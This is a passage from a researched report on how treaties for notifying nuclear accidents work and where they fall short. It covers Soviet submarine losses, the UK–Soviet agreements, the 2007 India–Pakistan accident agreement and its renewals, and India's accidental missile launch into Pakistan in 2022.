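The choice of recipients suggests that the Soviet government was telling the countries most worried about radiation, plus Washington, rather than acting under the 1977 agreement. Norway had no nuclear weapons and no accident agreement with Moscow, yet its prime minister received a message because the submarine had sunk off its coast. France did have an accident agreement but is not on the newspaper's list, which came from unnamed Soviet sources and may be incomplete.

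Chalker's summary supports the same conclusion, since it covers radioactivity but not weapons, and a notice under an accident agreement would have mentioned the warheads first. Soviet officials at first refused to say whether the submarine carried nuclear weapons. Soon afterwards, The Washington Post cited a Tass report that discussed the submarine's nuclear warheads and claimed they could withstand the pressure at that depth without leaking.

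A less serious case followed within three months, when a reactor accident disabled another Soviet submarine, of the Echo-2 class, on 26 June 1989. William Waldegrave, also of the Foreign Office, told Parliament that the accident was so minor that "no notification from the Soviet Government was expected and none was received" (Hansard, 1989). British officials evidently had some threshold for notification in mind, but Waldegrave did not say which agreement it came from.

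### The system that followed Chernobyl

The IAEA, the international body that promotes and inspects civil nuclear energy, appears in both submarine cases because governments had recently given it a part in accident reporting. They adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after Chernobyl and one week before the explosion on K-219.

A physical event triggers the Convention's duty to notify. A government must give notice when an accident at a nuclear reactor, or in another listed facility or activity, causes or may cause a transboundary release, meaning a release of radioactive material that could cross a border and affect safety in another country. It must notify the countries that may be affected and the IAEA, which passes information on to other states. Each accident agreement, by contrast, connects only two governments.

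Nuclear weapons are not on the Convention's list of facilities and activities whose accidents a government must report. Article 3 lets governments report other accidents but does not require it. If a bomb burned at an airfield and the wind carried plutonium abroad, the neighbouring countries would have no right under the Convention to be told. An accident agreement might not help them either, unless the fire also created a risk of detonation and war. Many weapons accidents could fall outside the reporting duties in both.

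Britain and the Soviet Union narrowed this gap a little with the *Agreement on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990), which Shevardnadze and Douglas Hurd, by then the British foreign secretary, signed in Moscow on 10 April. Each government "shall forthwith notify" the other directly of any accident on the Convention's mandatory list that happens on its territory and could be significant for the other's radiological safety. For Article 3 accidents, which include those with weapons, the two governments say only that they are "prepared to notify each other as soon as possible". The government where the accident happened decides whether its effects abroad could be significant. The agreement requires more than the Convention does, but a government can still choose not to report an accident with a weapon.

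Article 4 of the 1990 agreement requires a country that detects an exceptional rise in radiation not caused by its own facilities or activities to tell the other country and keep it informed. Swedish technicians faced this situation in April 1986, when they detected fallout from Chernobyl before Moscow had announced the accident. This duty applies even when there is no risk of war, unlike the 1971 duty to report unidentified objects detected by warning systems.

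Much of the 1990 agreement concerns information that the two governments would exchange before any accident. Each year they would send each other basic data on all their civil nuclear power plants. For eight named reactor units, four in each country, they would share far more, including drawings, piping diagrams, emergency plans, unscheduled shutdowns that might affect safety, and descriptions of the local weather and earthquake risk. The British units included one at Wylfa and one at Dungeness, and the Soviet units included one near Leningrad. If Moscow reported a fire at Leningrad, for example, British specialists could use the plant's layout to estimate what might escape, instead of relying on Moscow's assurances.

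The weapons agreements have nothing comparable in public, probably because a diagram of a warhead's safety devices could help an enemy, while one of a reactor's cooling system gives away little of military value.

The 1990 agreement requires a party to report an accident only if it happens on that party's own territory. This duty would not have applied to the submarines K-219 and *Komsomolets*, which both sank in international waters. The agreement also left the two governments' earlier commitments unchanged, so for a weapons accident at sea London still depended on the 1977 text and on whatever Moscow chose to disclose.

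### Collisions at sea

In May 1981, the British submarine HMS *Sceptre* collided with the Soviet nuclear missile submarine K-211. *Sceptre* needed months of repairs, according to The National Interest's *40 Years Ago, Two British and Russian Submarines Collided at Sea*. The British–Soviet accident agreement was then less than four years old, and it is unknown whether either government used it.

British secrecy about submarines makes such questions hard to answer. In March 1987 Lord Kennet asked whether London and Moscow had exchanged information about a British submarine that had lost part of its towed sonar, referring to a separate 1986 agreement on preventing incidents at sea. Lord Trefgarne replied for the government that ministers did not comment on submarine operations, and that any talks with Moscow about how that agreement was working "would be confidential" (Hansard, 1987). If the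 government took the same view of the 1977 agreement, it could have sent or received a notice without telling Parliament.

In February 2009 two allied missile submarines, Britain's HMS *Vanguard* and France's *Le Triomphant*, collided in the Atlantic. Digges (2009), writing for the Norwegian environmental group Bellona, reports that both were understood to be carrying nuclear warheads. Britain said they had touched at very low speed, with no injuries and "no compromise to nuclear safety" (quoted in *British-French Nuclear-armed Submarine Collision Disclosed*). Both returned to port under their own power.

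The French navy at first thought that *Le Triomphant* had hit a shipping container. An item in the U.S. Naval Institute's *How First Reports Are Usually Wrong* (2009) says that the navy learned the truth only through one of its regular exchanges of information with the Royal Navy. For some days, France did not know that *Le Triomphant* had collided with another nuclear-armed submarine, so no agreement could have made it report the collision during that time.

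Regular contact between the two allies did the work of an accident agreement here, though not especially fast.

No public record shows that London or Paris told Moscow about the collision. British ministers had described the agreements as covering the accidental release of a weapon. No weapon had left either submarine, so the agreements, read that way, probably did not require a notice. The 1986 Convention did not require one either, because no radioactivity had escaped. A voluntary message would have revealed to the Russians roughly where two missile submarines had been patrolling, which both navies try hard to conceal.

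There is a case for having notified Moscow anyway. John Large, a nuclear expert quoted in the same news report, said that navies look for quiet, deep water and so end up in the same places, which Russian and American submarines also use. If a Russian crew had heard the impact, Moscow would have faced an unexplained event involving other countries' nuclear forces. Article 5 of the 1971 agreement deals with that kind of uncertainty, but only between Washington and Moscow. The French and British agreements may or may not have an equivalent.

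### Whether the agreements still stand

In January 1988 David Mellor, a Foreign Office minister, gave Parliament a list of agreements with the Soviet Union "under which activity is currently conducted". The list included the 1967 hotline agreement and the 1977 accident agreement (Hansard, 1988). He did not say what the activity was, and for the accident agreement it may have been little more than keeping the hotline working.

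The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. The following month, Russia told foreign missions in Moscow that it would carry on the rights and obligations in Soviet treaties. These would have included the agreements with France and Britain, unless one of the parties had ended them. But this general declaration does not show what London, Paris and Moscow have since done about the two agreements.

The status of the US–Soviet agreements is easier to trace. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* lists both the 1971 agreement and the Washington–Moscow hotline as in force in January 2020. The French and British agreements are separate treaties, so this doesn't establish their status.

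It is unclear whether those two agreements and their hotlines have stayed in operation since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. An up-to-date treaty list from one of the three governments could show whether the agreements are still legally in force, but not whether the hotlines still work.

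## From the Lahore memorandum to the India–Pakistan agreement, 1999–2007

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. They share a long land border and both claim Kashmir, and a missile fired by one could reach the other within minutes. On 20 and 21 February 1999, the Indian prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, visited his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif, in Lahore to mark the start of a cross-border bus service. According to Arms Control Today's *India, Pakistan Agree on Security, Confidence-Building Measures*, the meeting allowed each government to acknowledge the other as a nuclear-weapon state, which the rest of the world refused to do.

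### The promise at Lahore

The two prime ministers agreed on a declaration. Their foreign secretaries, the civil servants who run the two foreign ministries, signed a more detailed memorandum of understanding on 21 February. In its third point, reproduced in NTI's *Lahore Declaration* (1999), the two sides promised to notify each other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident" that could create a risk of fallout "with adverse consequences for both sides" or of nuclear war.

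The three adjectives match those in Article 2 of the 1971 US–Soviet agreement, in the same order, but the mention of fallout was new. The 1971 text covers an accident only if it might lead to war, which made sense for two countries whose heartlands lay thousands of kilometres apart. Lahore is close to the Indian border, and a burning warhead there could contaminate Indian farmland even if nobody in Delhi mistook it for an attack.

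The memorandum left the two governments to choose a communication mechanism for such notices later. They promised to review existing links, such as the hotline between their Directors General of Military Operations (DGMOs), the army officers who run operations on each side. Experts were to settle the technical details before mid-1999.

### Eight years to a signature

By the middle of 1999 the two armies were fighting near Kargil, in Kashmir, after Pakistani forces crossed the Line of Control, the ceasefire line that divides the region. In December 2001 gunmen attacked India's parliament. India blamed a militant group based in Pakistan, and the two countries came close to war in 2002. Both governments had promised before these crises to report a nuclear accident, but they still had not agreed how.

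India made a 12-point peace offer in October 2003 (IDSA's *Indo-Pakistan Talks 2004*), and formal talks resumed early the next year. In June 2004 experts from both sides agreed to set up a "dedicated and secure" hotline between the foreign secretaries and to upgrade the one between the directors general of military operations (Business Standard's *India, Pakistan agree to N-test moratorium*). The military hotline had already helped ease tensions after violence on the Kashmir border (Kohlmeier's *India, Pakistan Hold Nuclear Talks*, 2004). The foreign secretaries' hotline was meant specifically to prevent nuclear misunderstandings.

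The experts finished an agreement on missile tests before they turned to accidents. India wanted all tests launched at least 50 km from the border and Pakistan offered 30 km, and in August 2005 they settled on 40 km (Dawn's *Accord on nuke hotline, missile tests with India*). The foreign secretaries signed the agreement in Islamabad on 3 October. The *Agreement Between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan*, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires notice of every flight test of a surface-to-surface ballistic missile, whether from land or sea. The notice must come at least three days before a five-day launch window opens. The missile must stay at least 40 km from the border and the Line of Control throughout its flight, and its planned impact area must be at least 75 km away.

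Each notice goes through the foreign ministries and embassies on a standard form. The sender only has to fill in the launch window, because the form already includes a statement that the launch site, path and impact area comply with the agreement. A launch notice is much easier to give than an accident notice, because the sender has planned the event and has days to write the message.

The missile agreement also does not cover cruise missiles, which are powered throughout their flight and can change course. Pakistan tested its first cruise missile on 11 August 2005, days after the experts agreed on the text. A Pakistani embassy official attributed the agreement's limits to reservations on both sides and hoped for wider commitments later, according to Arms Control Today's *India, Pakistan Sign Missile Notification Pact*.

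India gave Pakistan a draft accident agreement at the August 2005 talks, and Pakistan was still studying it in January 2006. An Indian spokesman quoted in Ramachandran's *Day One of foreign secretary-level talks* (2011) said that Pakistan had offered preliminary observations and would reply in detail before the experts next met.

Teams led by K.C. Singh of India's foreign ministry and Tariq Osman Hyder of Pakistan's met in Islamabad on 25 and 26 April 2006. Hyder's team included an official from the Strategic Plans Division, the body that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal (Dawn's *Pact to reduce risk of N-accidents discussed*). Hyder said it was the first time the two sides had discussed the draft together, and both men expected to finish in July (Mail & Guardian's *Pakistan, India reduce risk of 'accidental' nuclear war*, 2006).

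In July, however, bombs on commuter trains in Mumbai killed 186 people, and the peace process stopped for four months. When the foreign secretaries met again in November, the two sides initialled the agreement to fix its wording and promised to sign it soon (South Asia Terrorism Portal's *Joint Press Statement, India-Pakistan Foreign Secretary Talks November 14-15, 2006* (2006)).

Late on 18 February 2007, firebombs on the Samjhauta Express, a train between India and Pakistan, killed 68 people. Most were Muslims on their way home to Pakistan, according to DefenceTalk's *India, Pakistan sign nuke deal in defiance of train attacks* (2007). Pakistan's foreign minister, Khurshid Kasuri, went ahead with his visit to Delhi, and on 21 February Singh and Hyder signed the accident agreement, eight years to the day after the Lahore memorandum. India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, called keeping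 to the schedule "a reaffirmation of the commitment" to the dialogue (Suhrawardy, *India, Pakistan Sign Nuclear Deal*, 2007).

The two governments held the ceremony as planned, although the bombing gave them a good reason to postpone it. They had settled the wording three months earlier, so this does not show whether they could negotiate under pressure.

### Which accidents require a notice

*Agreement Between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan*, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, has eight short articles. Article 1 closely follows the 1971 model, so each side decides how to guard against accidents with its own nuclear weapons.

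Article 2 requires each party to notify the other immediately of any accident relating to nuclear weapons that could create a risk of fallout harming both sides or of nuclear war between them. The government responsible must also act at once to minimise the radiological consequences. The notification duty covers weapons under a party's "jurisdiction or control", so it would apply to an accident on a submarine at sea as well as on land.

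A further sentence limits the duty to accidents that may result in a transboundary release "of radiological safety significance or have security implication for the other Party".

The first half of that test almost certainly comes from the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Article 1 covers accidents that may cause an "international transboundary release that could be of radiological safety significance" for another state, and the 2007 text uses the same words. Both countries had joined the Convention by the end of 1989, but it only permits states to report weapons accidents. By using its test in an agreement about weapons, India and Pakistan made those reports compulsory between themselves. Britain and the Soviet Union had not made them compulsory in their 1990 agreement.

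The phrase about security is harder to interpret, but it makes more sense if it describes the accident. Mishra and Ahmed (2014) read it that way in *Cooperative Measures to Support the Indo-Pak Agreement on Reducing Risk from Accidents*, a joint study by an Indian and a Pakistani analyst. Grammatically, the phrase could also describe the release, but then no accident would count unless radioactive material crossed the border. A government could therefore stay silent about an accident that leaked nothing but looked like the start of an attack, even though Article 2 has just named nuclear war as a separate risk.

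Even so, the phrase is vague, because almost any mishap with a nuclear weapon could have some security implication for a hostile neighbour. A fire at a missile base might put part of the arsenal out of action or lead the army to move its remaining warheads, and the other side would want to know about either. A government that learned of such a fire months later could plausibly complain that it should have been told.

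The government that had the fire could reasonably answer that the sentence limits the duty in the first part of Article 2, so an accident must still create a risk of harmful fallout or nuclear war before anyone has to report it. On this reading the phrase adds very little, because every accident that might start a nuclear war has security implications for the other side. As under the 1971 agreement, the government that had the accident also judges the risk itself.

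The negotiators also did not define "accident". Mishra and Ahmed urged the two governments to agree on a working definition and quoted the US Department of Defense's as an example. It covers the launch, detonation, burning, theft or loss of a weapon, as well as several kinds of accident with weapon components. According to open sources cited in the study, India and Pakistan both store the fissile cores of their warheads apart from the other components, so an accident might involve a core on a lorry rather than a complete bomb. The phrase "relating to nuclear weapons" seems broad enough to cover that, but a government that preferred not to disclose the accident could argue that a core alone is not a weapon.

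### What happened to "unauthorised" and "unexplained"

The Lahore memorandum's words "unauthorised" and "unexplained" do not appear in the 2007 agreement, which refers only to accidents. The agreement also applies only to nuclear weapons, while the Lahore promise to give notice was worded broadly enough to cover a reactor accident. The table shows how each text would apply to four possible events.

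| Event | 1971 agreement | 1986 Convention | Lahore, 1999 | 2007 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warhead burns and spreads dangerous contamination on both sides of the border, but nobody fears an attack or a nuclear detonation | No duty | Voluntary | Notice required | Notice required |
| An officer fires a nuclear missile at the other country without orders | Notice required | No duty | Notice required | Only if this counts as an "accident" |
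| Warning radars detect unidentified objects, and war seems possible | Notice required | No duty | Arguably required, as an "unexplained" incident | No duty |
| A power reactor leaks, with serious contamination on both sides of the border | No duty | Notice required | Arguably required | No duty |

The loss in the last row hardly matters, because the Convention already covers reactors. The second and third rows matter more, because a launch without orders is one of the most likely ways for a nuclear war to start by mistake, and the 2007 text does not clearly cover it.

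The word "unauthorised" stayed in the Indian draft for at least five months. In January 2006 the draft's title still included the phrase "Nuclear Accidents or Unauthorised Use of Nuclear Weapons" (South Asia Terrorism Portal's *Joint Statement, India-Pakistan Foreign Secretary level talks in New Delhi* (2006)). By 26 April the joint statement from Islamabad gave the aim only as reducing "the risk from accidents relating to nuclear weapons" (Dawn's *N-accord with India in July likely* (2006)). The title therefore probably changed at the April talks or shortly before them.

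Neither delegation appears to have explained the change in public. Pakistan's detailed reply was due in those same months, so Pakistan may have requested the change. It had a motive, since a pact on unauthorised use would have drawn attention to the risk of someone taking control of one of its weapons. The scientist A.Q. Khan had already damaged the country's reputation by selling nuclear technology abroad through a secret network.

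India seems to have been comfortable with the narrower version, whoever suggested it. Singh told reporters in April that the draft was basically about minimising the risk from a radiological leak, and that the danger came from an accident rather than from intent. But according to Dawn, he was evasive about the remaining differences at that press conference, so his summary may have left out the most contentious points.

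Mishra and Ahmed do not discuss the missing words, but presume that the main motive for the agreement was to show the world that both countries were responsible nuclear powers. In April 2006, Hyder similarly told the press that progress on reducing risk mattered to "the world community in general" as well as to the two peoples. A government with that aim would prefer a text about safety to one that raised the possibility of losing control of its weapons.

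The omission of "unexplained" is harder to account for, because the reported titles of the Indian draft never included the word. A duty to report unexplained incidents could force a government to reveal what its radars had detected, and therefore how well they worked. Because missiles could arrive within minutes, the government might also get no answer in time. These are plausible reasons to leave the word out, but there is no direct evidence for them.

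The Lahore memorandum may still fill the gap. The preamble to the 2007 agreement recalls the memorandum, and Article 6 preserves the parties' obligations under existing international agreements. If one country had an unauthorised launch, the other could argue that the 1999 memorandum entitled it to notice. The first country could reply that the 2007 agreement had replaced the memorandum, or that a memorandum between two civil servants was never binding.

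### Hotlines, secrecy and the five-year term

After an accident, Article 3 requires each party to act in a way that reduces the chance of the other misinterpreting its actions, a duty similar to the one in Article 5 of the 1971 agreement. If the accident is likely to affect the other party, the party that had it must also pass on "relevant information" immediately. The negotiators did not define this term, whereas the 1986 Convention lists what a government must supply, including the time and place of the accident and the weather conditions needed to forecast where the radioactivity will go. Mishra and Ahmed concluded that the two countries needed a standing body to decide what information to exchange.

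Under Article 4, the two governments send urgent messages over the hotlines between their foreign secretaries and between their DGMOs, or over another link they agree on. The foreign secretaries' line was working by April 2006, when the experts discussed how to make it more secure. Either side may also use the links to ask for information, but the agreement does not expressly require the other to answer. The United States and the Soviet Union had added such a requirement in 1976, five years after their own agreement.

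The two hotlines connect diplomats and army operations officers, not the people who look after the weapons. In India a special safety authority reports to the Nuclear Command Authority, which the prime minister chairs, and in Pakistan the Strategic Plans Division is responsible. One of these bodies would have to pass an accident report to a diplomat or an army operations officer, who could then send it across the border. The officials who received it would then have to alert their own prime minister. The Washington–Moscow hotline, by contrast, carried messages between the leaders themselves.

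Having two hotlines could help if one failed, but it could also cause confusion if the diplomats and the soldiers sent different accounts, or if each assumed that the other had sent the notice. The Diplomat's *Looking Back at the 1999 India-Pakistan Lahore Declaration* (2022) argues that fifteen years after the signing, the two countries still had no mutually agreed procedures, and that it remained unclear which channel they would use and what they would tell each other.

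Under Article 5, a government that receives information may not pass it to a third country without the sender's consent, "except where it concerns environment, public health or safety". This confidentiality should make it easier for a government to report an accident honestly, because it need not worry that its neighbour will pass details of its arsenal to an ally. The exception is wide, since nearly everything about a radioactive leak concerns health or safety. If fallout from an accident in India were drifting over Pakistan towards Iran, Pakistan could warn Iran without India's consent. The missile-test agreement is stricter because its notices stay confidential unless both sides agree otherwise, with no exception for safety, although each country must separately warn aircraft and ships.

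Article 7 allows the parties to consult on how the agreement is working, "as mutually agreed", and to consider amendments. The wording follows the 1971 agreement and commits neither side to a meeting. The two governments had promised in their missile-test agreement to consult at least once a year, but they did not repeat that commitment here. Regular meetings would have been more useful for accidents than for missile tests, because the governments send test notices often enough to discover problems in practice but may never send an accident notice.

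Article 8 gives the agreement a fixed term of five years. The parties may extend it by agreement for five years at a time, and either may withdraw on six months' written notice. The 1971 agreement has unlimited duration. India and Pakistan had already used a five-year term and a six-month notice period in the missile-test agreement, so they may have carried both over. A fixed term gives the governments a regular occasion to revise the text, but it also lets either government allow the agreement to lapse by refusing to extend it, without publicly withdrawing.

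## Renewals and crises between India and Pakistan, 2007–2026

India and Pakistan announced five-year extensions of their 2007 agreement in 2012 and 2017. Neither government appears to have announced another in February 2022. An Indian cruise missile crashed in Pakistan 17 days after the 2017 extension ended.

### The extensions of 2012 and 2017

The first extension came out of ordinary talks. In December 2011, experts from India and Pakistan met for the first time in four years, because the peace dialogue had stopped after the 2008 attacks on Mumbai. They recommended to their foreign secretaries that the agreement continue for another five years, and both foreign ministries announced the extension on 21 February 2012, the day it took effect, according to Dawn (2012).

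The same experts reviewed the foreign secretaries' hotline and discussed how to prevent incidents between the two countries' navies, according to Pamir Times' *Pakistan and India agree to extend nuclear pacts*, which reprints Dawn's report from the talks. A source told Dawn that the experts had also agreed to extend the missile-test agreement. Neither government mentioned this extension in its official statement.

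By 2017 the dialogue had stopped again, and the two governments extended the agreement by correspondence. Dawn (2017) reports that Pakistan proposed an extension a few weeks before the term ended on 20 February. India accepted in a note verbale, an unsigned diplomatic note written in the third person.

The two governments presented the extension differently. In *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension* (2017), Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs took credit for the idea and called on both sides to stay engaged on strategic stability. The two-sentence notice from the Indian High Commission in Islamabad cites Article 8, on extensions, and the old expiry date, but does not mention Pakistan's proposal.

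Two governments that barely speak can still renew an agreement by exchanging notes, but they can even more easily let it lapse by doing nothing.

### No announcement in 2022

The second extension ran out on 20 February 2022. If the two governments extended the agreement again, they do not seem to have announced it.

Later writing doesn't settle whether the agreement was extended a third time. The Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024), a policy memo from an American research institute, treats the agreement as existing but untested. But the latest news report it cites on the agreement dates from February 2017, so its author may have assumed the extension.

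It is quite possible that the two governments extended the accident agreement without announcing it. In 2011 they left the missile-test agreement out of their statements, even though their experts had reportedly agreed to extend it. Pakistan also seems never to have accused India of letting the accident agreement lapse, even in March 2022, when it was publicly criticising India's handling of missiles.

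Alternatively, the agreement may have expired. Relations were worse in 2022 than in 2017, and India had kept diplomatic contact with Pakistan to a minimum since 2019. Both governments had publicised the earlier extensions, so their silence this time is some evidence that the agreement lapsed. Without a published note or a statement from either ministry, nobody outside the two governments can say with confidence whether it is in force.

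### The missile of 9 March 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. It was very probably a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) reconstructs the flight from official statements and open sources. The table combines that reconstruction with later announcements. Times are in Pakistani time, which is half an hour behind Indian time.

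| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March, 18:43:43 | Pakistan's air force detects a fast object near Sirsa, 104 km inside India, flying south-west |
| 18:46:45 | The object, which has turned north-west, crosses the border |
| 18:50:29 | It crashes near the town of Mian Channu after flying 124 km through Pakistani airspace |
| That night | Pakistan grounds military and civilian aircraft for nearly six hours and reportedly puts frontline bases and strike aircraft on high alert |
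| 10 March | Pakistan's military describes the flight to reporters, and its foreign ministry summons India's chargé d'affaires |
| 11 March | India's defence ministry acknowledges the launch |
| 14 March, 13:00 | The Pakistani bases reportedly end their alert |
| 15 March | India's defence minister addresses parliament |
| 23 August | The Indian Air Force announces the findings of its inquiry |

Pakistan detected the missile three minutes before it crossed the border. India could hardly have warned Pakistan in that time, even if the launch crew had reported the mistake at once. A call in the next hour would still have been useful, because Pakistan kept its aircraft grounded for much of the night and its bases on alert for days.

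The missile damaged civilian property but hurt nobody. Pakistani officers concluded that it was "certainly unarmed" and said they had not tried to shoot it down because their peacetime rules differ from their crisis rules. Several airliners were flying close to its path, and India had not given pilots the warning it would have issued before a planned test. BrahMos apparently has no self-destruct mechanism, so nobody could stop the missile after launch.

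Pakistan may also have seen less of the flight than it claimed. Its officers said they first detected the missile near Sirsa, but Indian officials said it had come from near Ambala, about 175 km away. The Federation of American Scientists finds the Indian account more likely because there is a known BrahMos base near Ambala and none near Sirsa. At the speed Pakistan reported, the missile would have taken three to four minutes to cover that distance, so Pakistani radars may have missed the first part of the flight and been unable to show where the missile came from.

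Pakistani and Indian accounts also differed on where the missile was heading. Pakistani officers thought it had been flying towards a firing range in Rajasthan before it turned. Indian defence sources said it had followed the path it would take in a war, with settings that kept it away from any real target. If the Indian sources were right, Pakistan was watching a missile fly part of an attack route.

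### Two days before India explained

India said nothing in public until Friday 11 March, when its defence ministry announced that "a technical malfunction led to the accidental firing of a missile" during routine maintenance. The ministry called the incident "deeply regrettable" and ordered a high-level inquiry. Pakistan's military had briefed reporters a day earlier, according to The Wire's *India Expresses Deep Regret Over Accidental Firing of Missile at Pakistan* (2022). Pakistan had also protested to the Indian chargé d'affaires on Thursday night, according to Udayavani's *India says missile that landed in Pakistan fired accidentally, orders high-level probe*.

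The evidence that India did not use the hotlines comes mainly from Pakistan. Pakistani officials said that India had not called on the military lines, and the political scientist Christopher Clary, in War on the Rocks' *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch*, cites several media accounts that India did not use the army hotline. According to the Stimson Center memo, India's foreign secretary also did not call his Pakistani counterpart. India has not published its correspondence, but its statements do not contradict these accounts.

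Pakistan could have called too. The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India Pakistan Missile Agreement* (2024) faults both governments for not using their hotlines. India had much more to explain, but a question from Pakistan's DGMO that evening would have made it harder for India to stay silent for two days.

Clary suggests two reasons for the delay. India may have hoped that Pakistan would not notice the missile or find the debris, which could give away its technology. Or it may not have known that the missile had crossed the border. The defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told parliament that India had "later learnt" where the missile had landed, without saying how much later. Not knowing where the missile had gone could explain a delay of some hours, but not the silence after Pakistan's press briefing on 10 March.

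India's explanation of the cause kept changing. The first statement blamed a malfunction during maintenance. Singh said on 15 March that the accident happened during maintenance and inspection, and the next day a large Indian newspaper reported that a simulation exercise had gone wrong. Officials then blamed human error. The Federation of American Scientists notes that India had a commercial reason to prefer that explanation, because it had agreed in January to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for about $375 million. A buyer would worry less about a crew's mistake than about a fault that could launch the missile.

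*India fires three officers for accidental BrahMos launch* (Kadidal, 2022) reports that the inquiry blamed officers for deviating from standard operating procedures, and that the air force dismissed three of them. The air force later gave more detail to an Indian high court. *Under The Shadow Of BrahMos*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review that is critical of India, reports that the combat team had known about the state of the missile's combat connectors, and that the air force described this as a critical oversight.

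Pakistan demanded a joint investigation on 12 March, and repeated the demand in August when it rejected the findings of India's own inquiry. It argued that India was blaming individual error to cover up systemic faults in its handling of "strategic weapons". India never agreed to a joint inquiry, and the 2007 agreement gave Pakistan no right to one.

### How close it came to a crisis

Clary cites reports that Pakistan considered retaliating, and perhaps prepared to, until it had inspected the crash site and found no serious damage. If so, Pakistan's restraint depended partly on where the missile fell. If it had hit a crowded building, Pakistani leaders would have faced a much harder decision, with no explanation from India for two days.

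The timing also helped. A ceasefire along the Line of Control had held since February 2021, Pakistan was preoccupied with Afghanistan, and India with its border with China. Three years earlier, after a suicide bombing in Kashmir, the two countries had carried out air strikes on each other's territory, and India had reportedly threatened a missile attack unless Pakistan returned a captured pilot. The Federation of American Scientists and Clary argue that an accidental launch in those weeks could have been catastrophic.

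The Stimson Center's article on political incentives gives more credit to the two governments, noting that Pakistan attributed no hostile intent to India and left the explanation to New Delhi, and that India then expressed regret in several official statements. This is fair, but Pakistan had to stay calm first, without help from India. Perhaps the most worrying part of the episode is that India faced so few consequences for its silence, which gave its officials no strong reason to act differently next time. APLN's *An Accidental Missile Launch and a Lesson for Indian Communications* attributes the mild reaction abroad more to the war in Ukraine than to anything India said.

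### Whether the 2007 agreement applied

India has a strong case that the agreement did not require it to notify Pakistan. Article 2 covers accidents "relating to nuclear weapons", and the missile carried no nuclear weapon. The Federation of American Scientists reports that an American intelligence centre lists BrahMos as conventional, and that no public evidence shows it can carry a nuclear warhead. FORCE's *Defence Minister Addresses the Parliament on Missile Misfire into Pakistan* (2022) describes the missile as an unarmed practice version. It could not have caused fallout without nuclear material on board. If the agreement had lapsed in February, India had no obligations to Pakistan under it.

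Pakistan's case rests on what its officers could know at the time. An unnamed Pakistani official quoted in DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022) called BrahMos nuclear-capable, as do many Indian news outlets. A radar operator cannot tell a practice missile from an armed one, so for almost seven minutes Pakistan was tracking a supersonic missile from a nuclear-armed rival and could not rule out a nuclear attack.

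The event fits some of the conditions in Article 2 well. A missile that crashes in a neighbour's territory has a "security implication" for that neighbour. Article 2 also asks only whether an accident "could create" a risk of nuclear war, and a stray missile could, at least during a crisis. But it is harder to show that the accident was one "relating to nuclear weapons". Pakistan could argue that an accident relates to nuclear weapons whenever the other side might reasonably mistake it for a nuclear attack. That argument strains the wording, and the sentence about security implications doesn't support it, because that sentence is meant to limit the duty to notify. India's reading is better, even though the agreement was meant to prevent this kind of misunderstanding.

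Article 3 imposes two duties, to avoid being misinterpreted and to send relevant information "forthwith", but only for an accident of the type described in Article 2. If the missile incident had counted as such an accident, two days of silence would have breached both duties.

Article 4, on the hotlines, is worded a little more loosely and covers "situations relating to the implementation of this Agreement". A government that suspects a nuclear accident in the other country could reasonably use a hotline to ask about it before knowing whether a nuclear weapon is involved. Pakistan could have asked India under Article 4 on 9 March, although India would not have been obliged to answer.

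Several other promises fit the event better than the 2007 agreement does:

- The promise in the Lahore memorandum of 1999 applied to any accidental or unexplained incident that could create a risk of nuclear war, with or without a nuclear weapon.
- In a 1991 agreement on airspace violations, quoted by Clary, each side promised to investigate any inadvertent violation promptly and inform the other's air force headquarters of the results "without delay".
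- In February 2021 the two DGMOs said that they would use their hotline to "resolve any unforeseen situation or misunderstanding".

Clary concludes that India's delay appears to contradict the 1991 agreement. India could answer that the agreement requires it to report the results of an investigation, and that it had none after two days. India can't make that argument about the DGMOs' promise, which it had made only a year earlier and which covered any stray missile, whatever it carried. But that promise was a joint statement by two armies, which has less legal weight than a treaty.

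The United States and the Soviet Union had dealt with this problem in their 1976 protocol, where the ATOM 444 message was for a stray missile without a nuclear weapon. They had understood that the danger lay in what the other side might think the missile carried. The Indian and Pakistani negotiators had that example available thirty years later, but wrote a trigger that depends on whether the weapon is actually nuclear, which only the country that fired it knows for certain.

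### Proposals to close the gap

Most of the proposals made since 2022 would extend the missile-test agreement to cruise missiles, an idea the experts had already disagreed about in December 2011. Clary supports the extension but accepts that it probably would not have prevented the accident. The Stimson Center memo argues that advance notice would have let Pakistan prepare for a missile that went off course. This is hard to accept, because India was not planning a test on 9 March and could not have given three days' notice of a launch it did not intend. Regular notices might still help by making an unannounced launch stand out.

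India has reasons to refuse. The Stimson Center's article on political incentives explains that India presents its cruise missiles as non-nuclear, while Pakistan has built cruise missiles that can carry nuclear warheads. The existing test agreement covers ballistic missiles because both sides saw them mainly as nuclear weapons. If India put BrahMos under the same rules, it would weaken its claim that the missile is conventional. A new agreement would also look like a concession to Pakistan's criticism. Indian officials can say they dealt with a single accident by dismissing the officers responsible and reviewing their procedures.

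India's concern about nuclear status is reasonable, but it applies mostly to putting cruise missiles into a *nuclear* agreement. The two governments could instead add a clause to the 1991 airspace agreement requiring each to telephone the other as soon as it learns that one of its missiles may have crossed the border. This would not require India to admit anything about warheads. India and Pakistan set some precedent when they agreed to announce large military exercises near the border, after a series of alarms over troop movements in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The political objection would remain, and it is probably the more important of the two.

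Clary also revived an old proposal for a secure hotline devoted to nuclear matters, which he thought would have suited this accident better than the link between army officers. He suggested that both countries make empty land, such as the Thar desert, the default target for their missiles. He modelled this on a 1994 arrangement in which the United States and Russia agreed to make the open ocean the default target for their long-range missiles. Within days of the launch, China's foreign ministry called for a notification mechanism between India and Pakistan but did not say what it should cover.

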